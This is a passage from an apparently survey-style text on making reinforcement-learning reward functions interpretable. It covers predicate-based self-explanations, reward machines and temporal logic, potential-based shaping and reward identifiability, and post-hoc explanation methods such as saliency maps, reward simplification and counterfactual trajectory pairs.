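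Relations can also help an agent work out why a demonstration succeeded. If someone shows a robot how to push a ring into a blue area, which happens to be area 1, and a block into a yellow area, which happens to be area 2, the robot can't tell whether the ring belongs in the blue area or in area 1. *Learning from Ambiguous Demonstrations with Self-Explanation Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Zha, Guan and Kambhampati, 2024) presents a method for such cases. In the paper's task, the colours can swap places between attempts, and only colour matters.

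Experts first supply the predicates, such as "ring at blue" and "ring at area 1", and a program that checks each one. A predicate pᵢ is 1 if true and −1 if false. A neural network then gives every predicate a weight uᵢ in each state. The network is trained to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, so predicates that separate the two tend to get high weights. Zha and colleagues call these weights the agent's self-explanation.

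The weights feed into an extra reward. The method adds up the weighted predicates and pays the agent for any increase, on top of the ordinary task reward r:

$$h(s) = \sum_i u_i\, p_i(s), \qquad \hat{r} = r + h(s') - h(s)$$

Suppose "ring at blue" has a weight of 0.8, "ring at area 1" has a weight of 0.1, and the blue area is now area 2. Before the push both predicates are false, so h is −0.9. Pushing the ring into the blue area raises h to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which earns an extra 1.6. Pushing it into area 1 raises h only to −0.7, which earns an extra 0.2.

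Because the extra reward is a difference, the agent gains nothing overall by moving the ring in and out of the area, as long as the weights don't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that extra rewards of this general form leave the best policy unchanged. However, their proof multiplies h(s′) by the discount factor, and Zha and colleagues do not, so the guarantee is exact only without discounting.

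Zha and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a simulated robot arm and on a version of Pacman, with 5 to 16 demonstrations for each. They compared it with standard methods that learn from both demonstrations and rewards and, for the robot tasks, with a method that only imitates. Over three runs of each, agents with self-explanations generally learned faster and more steadily and reached higher scores. The advantage was small in the easiest robot task when the baseline was already good at exploring.

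The explanation seems to have improved learning mostly as an input to the agent, rather than by changing the reward. The researchers tried giving the agent the weights as extra input, using them to compute the extra reward, and doing both. The two versions that received the weights as input did best, including the one with no extra reward. All three versions also received the predicate values, so knowing which predicates were true can't by itself explain the advantage.

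The weights usually made sense too. In the task with the ring and the block, they were correctly higher for colour than for area number. After the block was in place, one agent gave more weight to "ring at area 1" than to "ring at blue". This was harmless because only one area was still free and both descriptions fitted it, but a reader who saw only the weights from one moment could misunderstand the task. Zha and colleagues checked the explanations by looking at examples, and did not test whether people could use them.

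### Learning from reasons

Zha and colleagues' agents had to discover which relations mattered. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, instead told theirs in words which relations mattered. The agents, built at DeepMind, had to find the odd one out among four objects. For example, one object might be the only green one but share each of its other features with another object. The agent got a reward for choosing correctly, so the reward depended on a relation among all four objects.

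During training, a program produced two kinds of explanation. When the agent faced an object, it got a description such as "This is a large, striped, purple pentagon." After the agent chose, it got a reason for the reward, such as "Correct, it is uniquely green." The agent had to predict these sentences as well as output its actions. It earned no reward for predicting them and received no explanations during testing.

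Agents trained with explanations learned to choose correctly more than 90% of the time in both two-dimensional and three-dimensional worlds. Without explanations, agents stayed near chance in three dimensions, and in two dimensions they learned to choose correctly only when the odd object stood out by colour or position. In two dimensions, the agents without explanations also had to reconstruct the images they saw. This gave them far more information to learn from, so the benefit of explanations did not come simply from having an extra task.

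In another experiment, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the reward fitted three different rules equally well. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents without explanations mostly chose by colour, while agents whose explanations had mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time. All the agents had received the same rewards, so the difference came from the explanations, which singled out one of the three rules. A demonstrator could similarly clarify which of many possible rewards explains a demonstration.

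In a harder task, the agent could use a magic wand in three practice trials to change an object's colour, shape or texture. It had to discover which feature mattered in that episode, then choose correctly in a fourth trial worth 10 points. Agents without explanations failed to learn the task. On the hard levels, agents made progress only if they received the reasons for their rewards, and they also needed the object descriptions to learn the task fully in the time available.

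Explanations helped much less when they were true of the room but unrelated to what the agent was doing than when they fit the situation, and irrelevant sentences did not help at all. Agents also did not benefit from receiving the explanations as input instead of predicting them.

These results are strong evidence that explanations can improve learning, although all the tasks were variations on finding the odd one out, and the program that wrote the explanations already knew the right answer. They are weaker evidence that the agents can explain themselves, because nothing in the design forces an agent to choose for the reason it predicts. The agents also learned to predict the explanations much faster than they learned the tasks, so they could presumably produce good explanations while still making bad choices.

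Golivand and colleagues found that reasons can also make advice more useful. Their agent asks an expert what to do in the states where it is most uncertain, up to three times in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest. The expert can recommend an action alone or add the predicates that justify it. In Seaquest, the expert might advise moving up because oxygen is low, from which the agent can infer that nearby divers don't matter.

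GPT-5 wrote a reference list of rules, and the researchers measured how many of them the trained agent followed. In Kangaroo with a monkey as a threat, the agent followed one of four rules without advice, three with recommended actions and all four when the expert also gave reasons. In Seaquest, it followed 21%, 44% and 75% of the rules under the same three conditions. Both games were simplified, with some of the dangers removed. The expert's reasons concern actions, and the agent still takes its reward as given.

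### Where the predicates come from

Someone has to choose the predicates and decide how a program should check them. Zha and colleagues needed experts to provide 20 predicates for their most complicated robot task. *GRAIL* (2026) identifies this manual work as a shared limitation of earlier methods that combine logic with neural networks. Its method removes part of this work by learning from interaction how to judge whether a relation such as "left of" holds. But the learned meaning of a predicate may differ slightly from the one a reader assumes.

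The link to perception is a weak point even when people define everything by hand. Kaufmann and colleagues' reward code gets exact object positions from the game's software instead of finding objects in images. Puebla and Doumas wrote a special program to locate the ball and paddle by colour and shape. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on very good object tracking, which may not be available outside a simulator. If a shadow at the door is misclassified as a parcel, the rule "reward the robot when the parcel is at the door" will give a reward for the shadow. The rule would still look correct to a reader, and the robot could learn to produce more shadows.

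Predicates also discard information. Golivand and colleagues describe a version of Kangaroo with only three predicates, for being on a ladder, to its left or to its right. If the kangaroo is n steps to the left of a ladder, at least 6ⁿ different sequences of positions and postures (216 for three steps) have the same description. A reward written with only these predicates cannot distinguish between them, even if a designer would care about the difference.

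### Readable rules that are wrong

A function with a clear name can still be badly defined. Kaufmann and colleagues' Freeway reward multiplies the output of a function called "progress_made" by 0.1. Suppose this function returned the chicken's height as a fraction of the screen, instead of its latest movement. A chicken waiting just below the top would then earn almost 0.1 at every step. With their discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever would be worth almost 10, while a crossing earns 1 and sends the chicken back to the bottom. The trained agents crossed about 32 times per game, so the real function did not have this effect, but a reader could not have known that from its name alone.

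The sizes of rewards can be wrong even if every definition is right. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a language model may lack information about how often events happen in a game, which is needed to balance one reward against another. A small reward for a common event can outweigh a large reward for a rare one, as the reward for hitting targets did in the boat race.

Golivand and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a rule that seemed sensible. In a version of Kangaroo without threats, their agent learned to play almost perfectly by itself. They then added the advice "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", and made the agent assign a higher value to going up than to any other action there. The agent got stuck in a loop, climbing down the ladder so that it could climb up again. Rewarding height gained and penalizing height lost by the same amount would have removed the benefit of looping.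 Rewarding only the first climb would also work, but the rule would then need a record of past events, which a list of current facts does not contain.

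## Rewards written as automata and temporal logic

A designer needs a record of past events to reward only the kangaroo's first climb, and the same goes for many ordinary errands. Suppose an office robot has to fetch a coffee and then deliver it to an office. Entering the office should earn a reward only if the robot has already picked up a coffee, but a reward function based only on the robot's position gives the same reward either way. Researchers call a reward non-Markovian when it depends on past events that the current state doesn't record.

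### A reward machine for fetching coffee

A reward machine is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them as events happen. Its current state records the part of the past that matters for the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define the simplest kind by listing its parts:

- a finite set U of machine states, including a starting state u₀, and a set F of terminal states that end the episode
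- a set P of events that a program can detect, such as "coffee" and "office"
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state if the machine is in state u and the set of events σ occurs
- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the reward for that step

A separate labelling function connects the machine to the environment by listing the events that occur at each step.

The example office also contains decorations, which break if the robot steps on them. The machine starts in the state "no coffee" and has one other ordinary state, "has coffee".

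| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No coffee | coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | office, and no decoration | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | decoration | End | 0 |

If anything else happens, the machine stays in the same state and the reward is 0. An episode might go like this:

| Step | What the robot does | Event | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
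| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Enters the office | office | No coffee | 0 |
| 2 | Walks down the corridor | none | No coffee | 0 |
| 3 | Picks up a coffee | coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| 4 | Walks back | none | Has coffee | 0 |
| 5 | Enters the office | office | End | 1 |

The robot enters the same office at steps 1 and 5, but only step 5 earns a reward. The machine's state explains the difference, because by step 5 it is "has coffee" as a result of what the robot did at step 3. This explanation is faithful because the machine computes the reward. It also passes a counterfactual test, since the same move from "no coffee" earns 0. The change of state also shows that step 3 was progress, although it earned 0.

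### How agents use the machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed reward machines to help agents learn, not to help people read rewards. An agent normally has to discover its reward function by trial and error. They argue that since somebody has to program that function anyway, the agent might as well be given its structure.

The agent receives the machine's state along with its usual observations. Together these contain everything the reward depends on, so ordinary learning methods work again. The agent can also learn more from each step. At step 1, the robot entered the office without coffee and earned 0. Under the machine's rules, the same move would have earned 1 in the state "has coffee", and the agent learns from both versions. By the time it first finds the coffee, it may already know the way to the office.

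In a grid version of the office, agents that learned from these counterfactual experiences solved four tasks optimally and did so much faster than agents that only received the machine's state. In a harder test, a simulated robot shaped like a cheetah earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. It averaged 9 laps per episode by the end of training with counterfactual experiences, but without them it was no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days to run. Another method trained a separate skill for each transition in the machine and reached about 6 laps. This method learned quickly, but it trained each skill without accounting for what came next, so the robot ran past the turning points at full speed.

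A program can also use the machine to generate extra rewards that guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that extra rewards of this kind don't change which policy is best. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot then gets 0.09 for each step it wanders without coffee, 0 for picking up the coffee and 0.9 for breaking a decoration on the way to it. The best policy is still to deliver the coffee, because the extra rewards raise the return of every policy by the same 0.9. Wandering forever, for example, is now worth 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 instead of 0. But somebody who saw only these rewards might conclude that the designer wanted the decorations broken, so an explanation should start from the original machine.

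### The same task in temporal logic

A designer can also write the task as a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The version for finite traces, LTLf, applies to a record of events that comes to an end, such as an episode. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, give its main operators. X φ means that φ is true at the next step. φ₁ U φ₂ means that φ₂ becomes true at some point and φ₁ is true at every step until then. F φ means that φ is true now or at some later step. The coffee task becomes:

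$$\neg F\,\text{decoration} \;\wedge\; F(\text{coffee} \wedge X F\,\text{office})$$

In words, the robot never breaks a decoration, and at some point it gets a coffee and later reaches the office. The episode above satisfies the formula, but it would not have if it had ended at step 4, because the robot's only visit to the office would have come before it got the coffee.

Software can translate an LTLf formula into a simple reward machine, an automaton that gives a reward of 1 when the robot completes the task. The formula is usually easier to write, but the machine shows how far the robot has got. Reward machines can also express rewards that a true-or-false formula can't, such as 1,000 points for every lap. But because a machine has a fixed number of states, it can't count without limit. For example, it can't check that a robot returns as many cups as it took if there is no limit on the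 number of cups.

The translation can also turn a short formula into a large machine. Suppose a robot must collect ten items in any order. The formula fits on one line, F item₁ ∧ F item₂ ∧ … ∧ F item₁₀, but the machine needs a separate state for each combination of items the robot might already have, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) warn in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* that such translations typically produce large automata, which can obscure the original task.

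They instead keep the machine small and use temporal formulas as its events. They write these in signal temporal logic, which describes measurements that change over time and also gives the margin by which a condition holds. If a car must stay more than 10 metres from the next one and is 12 metres away, the margin is 2. A designer can also run several small machines side by side and add up their weighted rewards, as in reward decomposition.

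### First-order reward machines

*FORM* addresses the size problem by putting first-order formulas on a machine's transitions. In its example, an agent on a grid of numbered, coloured checkpoints has to visit all the yellow ones, then any blue one, and then the goal. An ordinary machine refers to each checkpoint separately and needs extra states for the orders in which the agent might visit the yellow ones. A first-order machine has one transition for "all yellow", one for "any blue" and one for the goal, however many checkpoints there are.

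The "all yellow" transition still requires a memory, which *FORM* keeps outside the diagram. A program records every checkpoint the agent has visited since the machine entered its current state. If there are six yellow checkpoints, a reader needs both that record and the machine's state to see why the latest visit completed the set.

In these experiments, a program that searches for logical rules learned the machines from the agent's recorded episodes. The table shows how long its final, successful search took, compared with a search for an ordinary machine.

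| Task | Ordinary machine | First-order machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 16.3 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, avoiding lava | 0.6 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Any blue, all yellow, number 7, then the goal | Not found within an hour | 12.8 seconds |

In the task with lava, both kinds of machine need the same number of states, so the first-order version had almost no advantage. The grid had only two yellow checkpoints, but the machine for the yellow task also worked unchanged in grids with four or six. In those grids, the agent had to retrain only its policy for visiting yellow checkpoints, and it learned much faster than an agent that started from scratch.

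### Formulas that use raw measurements

*FORM* still needs a labelling function to report which checkpoint the agent has reached. Olivieri and colleagues remove most of this work by letting temporal formulas refer directly to numbers and other data. In their warehouse example, the event "the robot has reached the right box" becomes a condition on its position (x, y), the box's identity number i and its weight:

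$$(x - x_o)^2 + (y - y_o)^2 < r^2 \;\wedge\; i = \text{H123} \;\wedge\; \text{weight} < 10$$

A general-purpose program called an SMT solver checks at each step whether the condition is true. The designer writes the formula and doesn't have to write a separate detector for each event. A reader can also see exactly how close counts as having reached the box, which the word "reached" alone wouldn't specify. The full logic can compare a measurement with its value at the next step, but Olivieri and colleagues leave out such comparisons because they can make some questions about a formula impossible for any program to settle.

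They tested the method on a simulated car and a simulated robot arm, with 20 training runs for each learning method. In one parking task, the car has to pass within 0.03 units of a checkpoint and then reach a goal. Agents rarely earn rewards in such tasks, so the researchers combined counterfactual experiences with hindsight experience replay (the "HER" of the title), which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the agent ended up. In the hardest parking task, the car has to pass two checkpoints in either order and then reach a particular parking space, and only the combined method learned a successful policy. No method had the best success rate in all the robot-arm tasks.

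*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) puts similar conditions directly on a machine's transitions. In a version of the office world, the condition for entering an office might be written as "x is at least 5 and below 6, and y is at least 5 and below 6". Agents with these machines did exactly as well as agents with ordinary reward machines when both started from the same random seed, as one would expect, since the rewards were the same and only the notation differed.

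Krug and Neider consider such conditions more interpretable than event labels. The conditions are more explicit, but a reader needs a map to know that these coordinates mean the left inner office. A designer could show both, since the label "office" is easier to read if it is reliable, and the coordinates are easier to check.

### Machines learned from experience

So far the designer has mostly written the machine or formula. If the reward function is hidden, a program can try to reconstruct it from the rewards an agent receives. Krug and Neider's program starts with a single-state machine. Whenever an actual reward differs from the machine's prediction, the program saves that episode as a counterexample and looks for the smallest machine that fits all the saved counterexamples. The learner in *FORM* also favors small machines, which helps readability and tends to remove irrelevant events.

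A learned machine fits the rewards seen so far but may be wrong about others. In one of Krug and Neider's tasks, the robot visits two offices and returns to its starting point, earning 1, 2 and then 10 points. When they supplied the possible conditions, the program found machines that gave the right reward in every possible episode. These machines had one state fewer than the original, a difference that could not be detected because the episode ends with the last reward.

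When the program also had to find the boundaries of the offices in a continuous space, it placed one at 4.99994980 instead of 5 and another at 6.00046406 instead of 6. These errors hardly matter in practice because the world is 15 units wide. However, Krug and Neider rounded the numbers to two decimal places to make their diagram readable, so the machine that readers see is not quite the one that computes the rewards. In the full version, the program also lengthens each condition by adding the negation of every other condition at that state, to keep two transitions from applying at once.

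In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) use neural methods to learn every part of the machine. A network converts each observation, which can be an image, into probabilities for a set of symbols. For each symbol, a table gives the probability of moving from one machine state to another. The network and table are trained together to predict the rewards. Over five runs per task, agents with these machines generally earned more reward than agents with a recurrent network, a standard neural network with memory. The advantage was largest in tasks where the agent had to avoid certain items.

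Dewidar and Umili call their approach far more explainable than ordinary deep reinforcement learning because automata are finite and compact. I would make a weaker claim, that the table can be compact but nothing in training makes it so. With 5 symbols and 30 states, their table contains 5 × 30 × 30 = 4,500 probabilities, compared with 125 for 5 symbols and 5 states, and the agents earned about the same reward with either. One setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, and if they get there, a reader can draw the result as an ordinary machine. Otherwise the machine might be 70% in one state and 30% in another. The symbols also have no names, so a reader has to work out what symbol 3 means from the observations that produce it.

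### Who labels the events

Like the rule about parcels at the door, the coffee machine is only as reliable as the program that detects its events. If this labelling function mistakes tea for coffee, the machine enters the state "has coffee" when the agent has tea. Olivieri and colleagues complain that most earlier work treats labelling functions as black boxes, which makes errors more likely and the formulas harder to interpret.

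Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) write in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods that use formal languages rely on hand-made labelling functions, which get their information from the simulator. Outside a simulator, a program may have only camera images. Li and colleagues instead train a classifier on recorded episodes with every step correctly labelled. The agent can then calculate its own reward for any reward machine that uses those labels. In an image-based grid and a simulated robotics task, the method produced the right behaviour even for tasks absent from the recordings, while methods that tried to learn whole instructions at once failed.

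This makes reward machines usable in more places, but the readable part then depends on a neural network. Conditions on raw measurements can replace the network only if the measurements are meaningful. Dewidar and Umili's images contain 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. A condition like Krug and Neider's, with a lower and an upper limit for each number, would need 24,576 limits, and no one could tell from them whether the picture showed a coffee. To explain a reward in such a setting, someone would have to test the network as well as read the machine.

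### Whether people can read them

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues say that reward machines make it possible to trace why an agent receives a reward, but they did not test this on people. The coffee example supports them, since people can plausibly follow a machine with two states. The interpretability claims in *FORM* and in the papers by Olivieri and colleagues, Krug and Neider, and Dewidar and Umili were not tested on people either, as the experiments in these papers measure how well agents learn.

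*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested a formal notation on 40 laypeople. They took a tutorial in the notation, a language for asking questions about a driving agent, and then did exercises on its syntax and meaning. The questions were about the agent's behaviour, so the study doesn't show whether people would understand a reward machine.

Even people who understand a reward function may misjudge the behavior it will produce. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants tried to pick the reward functions that would produce better policies. Those who saw only the reward functions succeeded 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than random guessing. Success rose to 93% when participants also saw a score for how well each reward function agreed with human preferences. The same problem seems likely to arise with reward machines,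 though the study did not use them.

### Exact formulas that leave something out

Olivieri and colleagues' parking tasks show how an exact formula can miss part of what its name suggests. In the two harder tasks, the car has parked correctly when

$$|x - a| + 0.2\,|y - b| + 0.02\,|\sin\theta - 0| + 0.02\,|\cos\theta - 1| < 0.0144$$

where (a, b) is the parking space and θ is the car's angle from the desired direction. If the car is in exactly the right place but turned by 33 degrees, the left side is 0.02 × (0.545 + 0.161), or about 0.0141. The formula therefore accepts a car that is visibly crooked.

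The formula also omits the car's velocity, which the simulator reports, so a car that drives straight through the space counts as parked. The success rates can't show whether this happened, because an episode counts as a success when the agent reaches the goal that the formula defines. Requiring a low speed would take only one more condition.

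## Interpreting a reward function after it has been learned

A missing velocity term is easy to spot in a written reward formula but not in a neural network. Researchers have tried to explain reward networks after training, but very different reward functions can produce identical behaviour, an ambiguity that also affects inverse reinforcement learning.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer over a bridge or along a side street. It earns 10 for delivering over the bridge, 8 for delivering by the side street, and nothing for getting halfway. Now give every place s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

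$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping, the method behind the coffee robot's extra rewards. If the bridge has a potential of 5, everywhere else has 0, and γ is 1, the rewards become:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depot to bridge | 0 | 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Bridge to customer | 10 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 |
| Bridge back to depot | 0 | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 |
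| Depot to side street | 0 | 0 |
| Side street to customer | 8 | 8 |

The bridge is still the best route, with a total of 10 against 8. The robot can't collect the first 5 repeatedly, because turning back subtracts 5. But a simple explanation of the reward is now different, since the original function rewards only deliveries, while the shaped one seems to reward the bridge as much as the delivery.

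To see why the best policy never changes, add up the extra terms over an episode of T steps, with discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes: each potential added at one step cancels at the next. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. In an endless episode with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to 0, which gives the same result. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

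Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, also proved the converse, that any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping or multiplying them all by a positive constant can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that uses the potentials as its initial values. The bridge's 5 therefore works like an initial guess that being on the bridge is worth 5. It helps the robot learn but gives no information about what the designer wants.

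### What data can settle

More data doesn't always reveal which reward function is the right one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what would remain unknown even with unlimited data. A reward is partially identifiable if the data narrow it down to a set of candidates but can't pick one. Some of their results are:

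| Data | What the data leave open |
| --- | --- |
| Behaviour of a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Behaviour of an expert who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
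| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |

In the last two rows, "noisy" means that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. This noise helps because the share of people who choose A shows how much better A is. Choices made without mistakes would show only which clip is better.

The robot's two reward functions both give 10 for the full trip over the bridge, so comparing whole trips can't distinguish them. Comparing a clip of the first step with a clip of the second can, because the original function gives the second clip a much higher reward, while the shaped one rewards both equally. The clips also have to vary in length, since adding 3 to the reward for every step would not affect any comparison between clips of equal length.

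These results assume that the learning program has the right model of how people choose, which it rarely does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that, outside very narrow domains, nobody will realistically be able to remove all the ambiguity from rewards inferred from behaviour.

Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity is usually harmless if the agent trains and works in the same environment, because the candidate reward functions agree on the best policy. The ambiguity matters more when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability. Rewards of 0 for A and 10 for B average 5, and so do rewards of 20 for A and −10 for B, so an expert would behave the same way under either. If B's probability rises to 90% in a new environment, the averages become 9 and −7. Skalse and colleagues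 proved that wherever the probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give any average reward under the new probabilities.

### Saliency maps

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud and colleagues made saliency maps for learned rewards. For a small grid, they calculated how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the reward. For Atari games, they blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the reward changed.

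In the grid, the agent gets a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal square in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The network received images of the grid before and after each move and was trained directly on the true reward, which is much easier than learning from human judgements. The agent covers the goal when it arrives, so only the earlier image shows where the goal was. The saliency map showed that the network made little use of that image.

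The researchers guessed that the network's reward depended on whether a goal was still visible after the agent's move. When they deleted the goal from the grid, the network gave a reward of nearly 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal and the agent covered one of the two, the reward was nearly 0. With many goals on the grid, the reward was strongly negative. These tests showed that the network had learned to penalise visible goals.

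Agents trained on this faulty reward in a grid with two goals did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, even though the flaw looks serious. Covering one goal still earned slightly more than covering none. The flaw would matter if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

The Atari results were similar. In Breakout, the network relied mostly on the ball. In Seaquest, it relied on the score display, which changes at the moment the player scores. Hiding the display left the Breakout rewards unchanged and made the Seaquest rewards much noisier, as the maps had suggested. Michaud and colleagues then trained agents on these rewards and measured their real scores:

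| Game | Score display | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

In Seaquest, the learned reward did better with the display hidden, measured against the true reward, although the maps suggested that hiding it would make the learned reward worse. Each figure seems to come from a single trained agent, so the improvement may be chance, but there is no sign of harm.

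Saliency maps describe the learned reward function, including features that make no difference to behaviour. A map of the robot's shaped reward would highlight the bridge. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 would make a map much brighter without changing what the agent does. A tiny change that swaps the ranking of the best and second-best outcomes, however, could completely change its behaviour. Michaud and colleagues conclude that interpreting rewards may require different tools from interpreting policies, and they warn that their own tools could give engineers a false sense of security.

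### Rewriting a reward in a simpler form

If many reward functions are equivalent, a program can look for one that is easy to read. Jenner and Gleave do this by adding shaping to a learned reward and adjusting the potentials to make the result as simple as possible:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; J\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big)$$

The cost J measures how hard the reward function is to interpret. The sparsity cost is the average absolute reward, so it favours functions that give 0 almost everywhere. The smoothness cost is the average difference between consecutive rewards. Logarithmic versions of both were also tried. A small neural network or a table supplies the potentials. The method needs only the outputs of the original reward function, however complicated it is inside.

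Different costs can favour different versions of a reward function. For the robot, the absolute values of the original rewards add up to 18 and those of the shaped rewards to 23, so the original scores better on sparsity. On a trip over the bridge, the original rewards jump by 10 and the shaped ones don't change, so the shaped version scores better on smoothness. Jenner and Gleave suggest showing users the results of several costs.

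Sparsity can also favour a version that nobody intended. If the depot, bridge and side street all have a potential of 8, the robot gets 2 for delivering over the bridge and 0 for everything else. No version of this reward is sparser, and the bridge is still the best route. But a reader would conclude that deliveries by the side street are worthless, even though the designer gave them 8 points.

On a 10 × 10 grid, Jenner and Gleave took simple rewards, such as 1 for reaching a goal, and disguised them with shaping, including random potentials. Their search recovered something close to the original each time. Rewards learned from simulated demonstrations or comparisons were much harder to simplify. They still looked noisy after the search, and the researchers didn't find them easy to understand. In mountain car, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, the learned rewards became clearly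 simpler but kept some noise.

Shaping removed all the noise from disguised versions of the true reward, so the noise it left in the learned reward probably reflects real errors by the network. I think this is the most useful result because it separates harmless differences from ones that could affect behaviour. However, the researchers judged readability from plots and did not test whether other people understood the simplified rewards better.

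The guarantee also covers only the best policy. Shaping can make that policy easier or harder to find, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents this method as the way to evaluate rewards through readable representations, and suggests that features of the shaped reward may also apply to the original. The two versions do share the same best policy, but they can give different rewards for the same step, as the bridge example shows.

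### Contrasting pairs of trajectories

People often explain a choice by comparing it with an alternative. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner and colleagues apply this idea to rewards. Each explanation shows two short trajectories that start in the same state, and the average reward per step for each. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, a user might guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

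A program could generate endless pairs, so the researchers score each one on six criteria:

- **Validity:** the two trajectories get very different rewards.
- **Proximity:** they are otherwise similar.
- **Diversity:** the pair differs from those the user has already seen.
- **State importance:** they split at a point where the agent strongly prefers some actions to others.
- **Realisticness:** the alternative earns a high reward compared with the original, as a trained agent's behaviour would.
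- **Sparsity:** both trajectories are short.

The program scales each score to between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted sum. Its main search method starts from each state in the original trajectory and builds an alternative one action at a time. Before choosing each action, it tries random continuations and scores the resulting pairs. A faster method departs from the original three times and then follows the agent's usual policy.

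The researchers tested the explanations in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. A program learned a reward function from 1,000 expert trajectories. The researchers then used a second neural network in place of human interpreters, training it on 800 explanations and having it predict the average rewards of new trajectories.

The proxy's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true outputs of the reward function, so they accounted for at most about 36% of the variation. The proxy learned the most from the main search's explanations, significantly less from the faster method's, and much less from random pairs. The main search took about 15 seconds per explanation, compared with 5 for the faster method. Giving more weight to validity helped the proxy most. Giving more weight to sparsity helped little or not at all, though people might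 benefit more from short examples than a network does.

A correlation of 0.60 shows that the pairs contain information about the reward, but it probably overestimates what a person would learn from them. The proxy learned from 800 pairs, more than most people would look at, and was given 46 ready-made features, such as how long the agent used an item. Wehner and colleagues tested only one reward function, which was noisy, and they leave a study with people to future work.

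The pairs also describe just one of the equivalent reward functions. Both trajectories start in the same place, so the starting potential cancels, but they can end in different places, so the ending potentials may not. For example, the original function gives 0 for both the robot's step onto the bridge and its step into the side street. The shaped function gives 5 for the bridge and 0 for the side street, which would suggest that the bridge matters in itself. Jenner and Gleave recommend simplifying the reward before using any other tool, which might reduce this problem.

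*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the technique to an agent's actions, searching for small changes that would have earned more reward. In one example, slightly different insulin doses raise a simulated patient's total reward from 12.8 to 13.7. The reward function is known in advance, so the explanation is about the doses rather than the reward function.

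### Rewards learned as trees

Another approach is to learn a reward function that people can read from the start. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) represent the reward function as a decision tree. It is like the trees that Puebla and Doumas grew for Breakout, but each leaf holds a reward instead of a value.

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, refine the method. A program first uses people's comparisons to give each whole trajectory a score. The reward at a leaf is then an average of these scores per step, weighted by how long each trajectory spends there:

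$$r_\ell = \frac{\sum_i n_{i\ell}\,(g_i/T_i)}{\sum_i n_{i\ell}}$$

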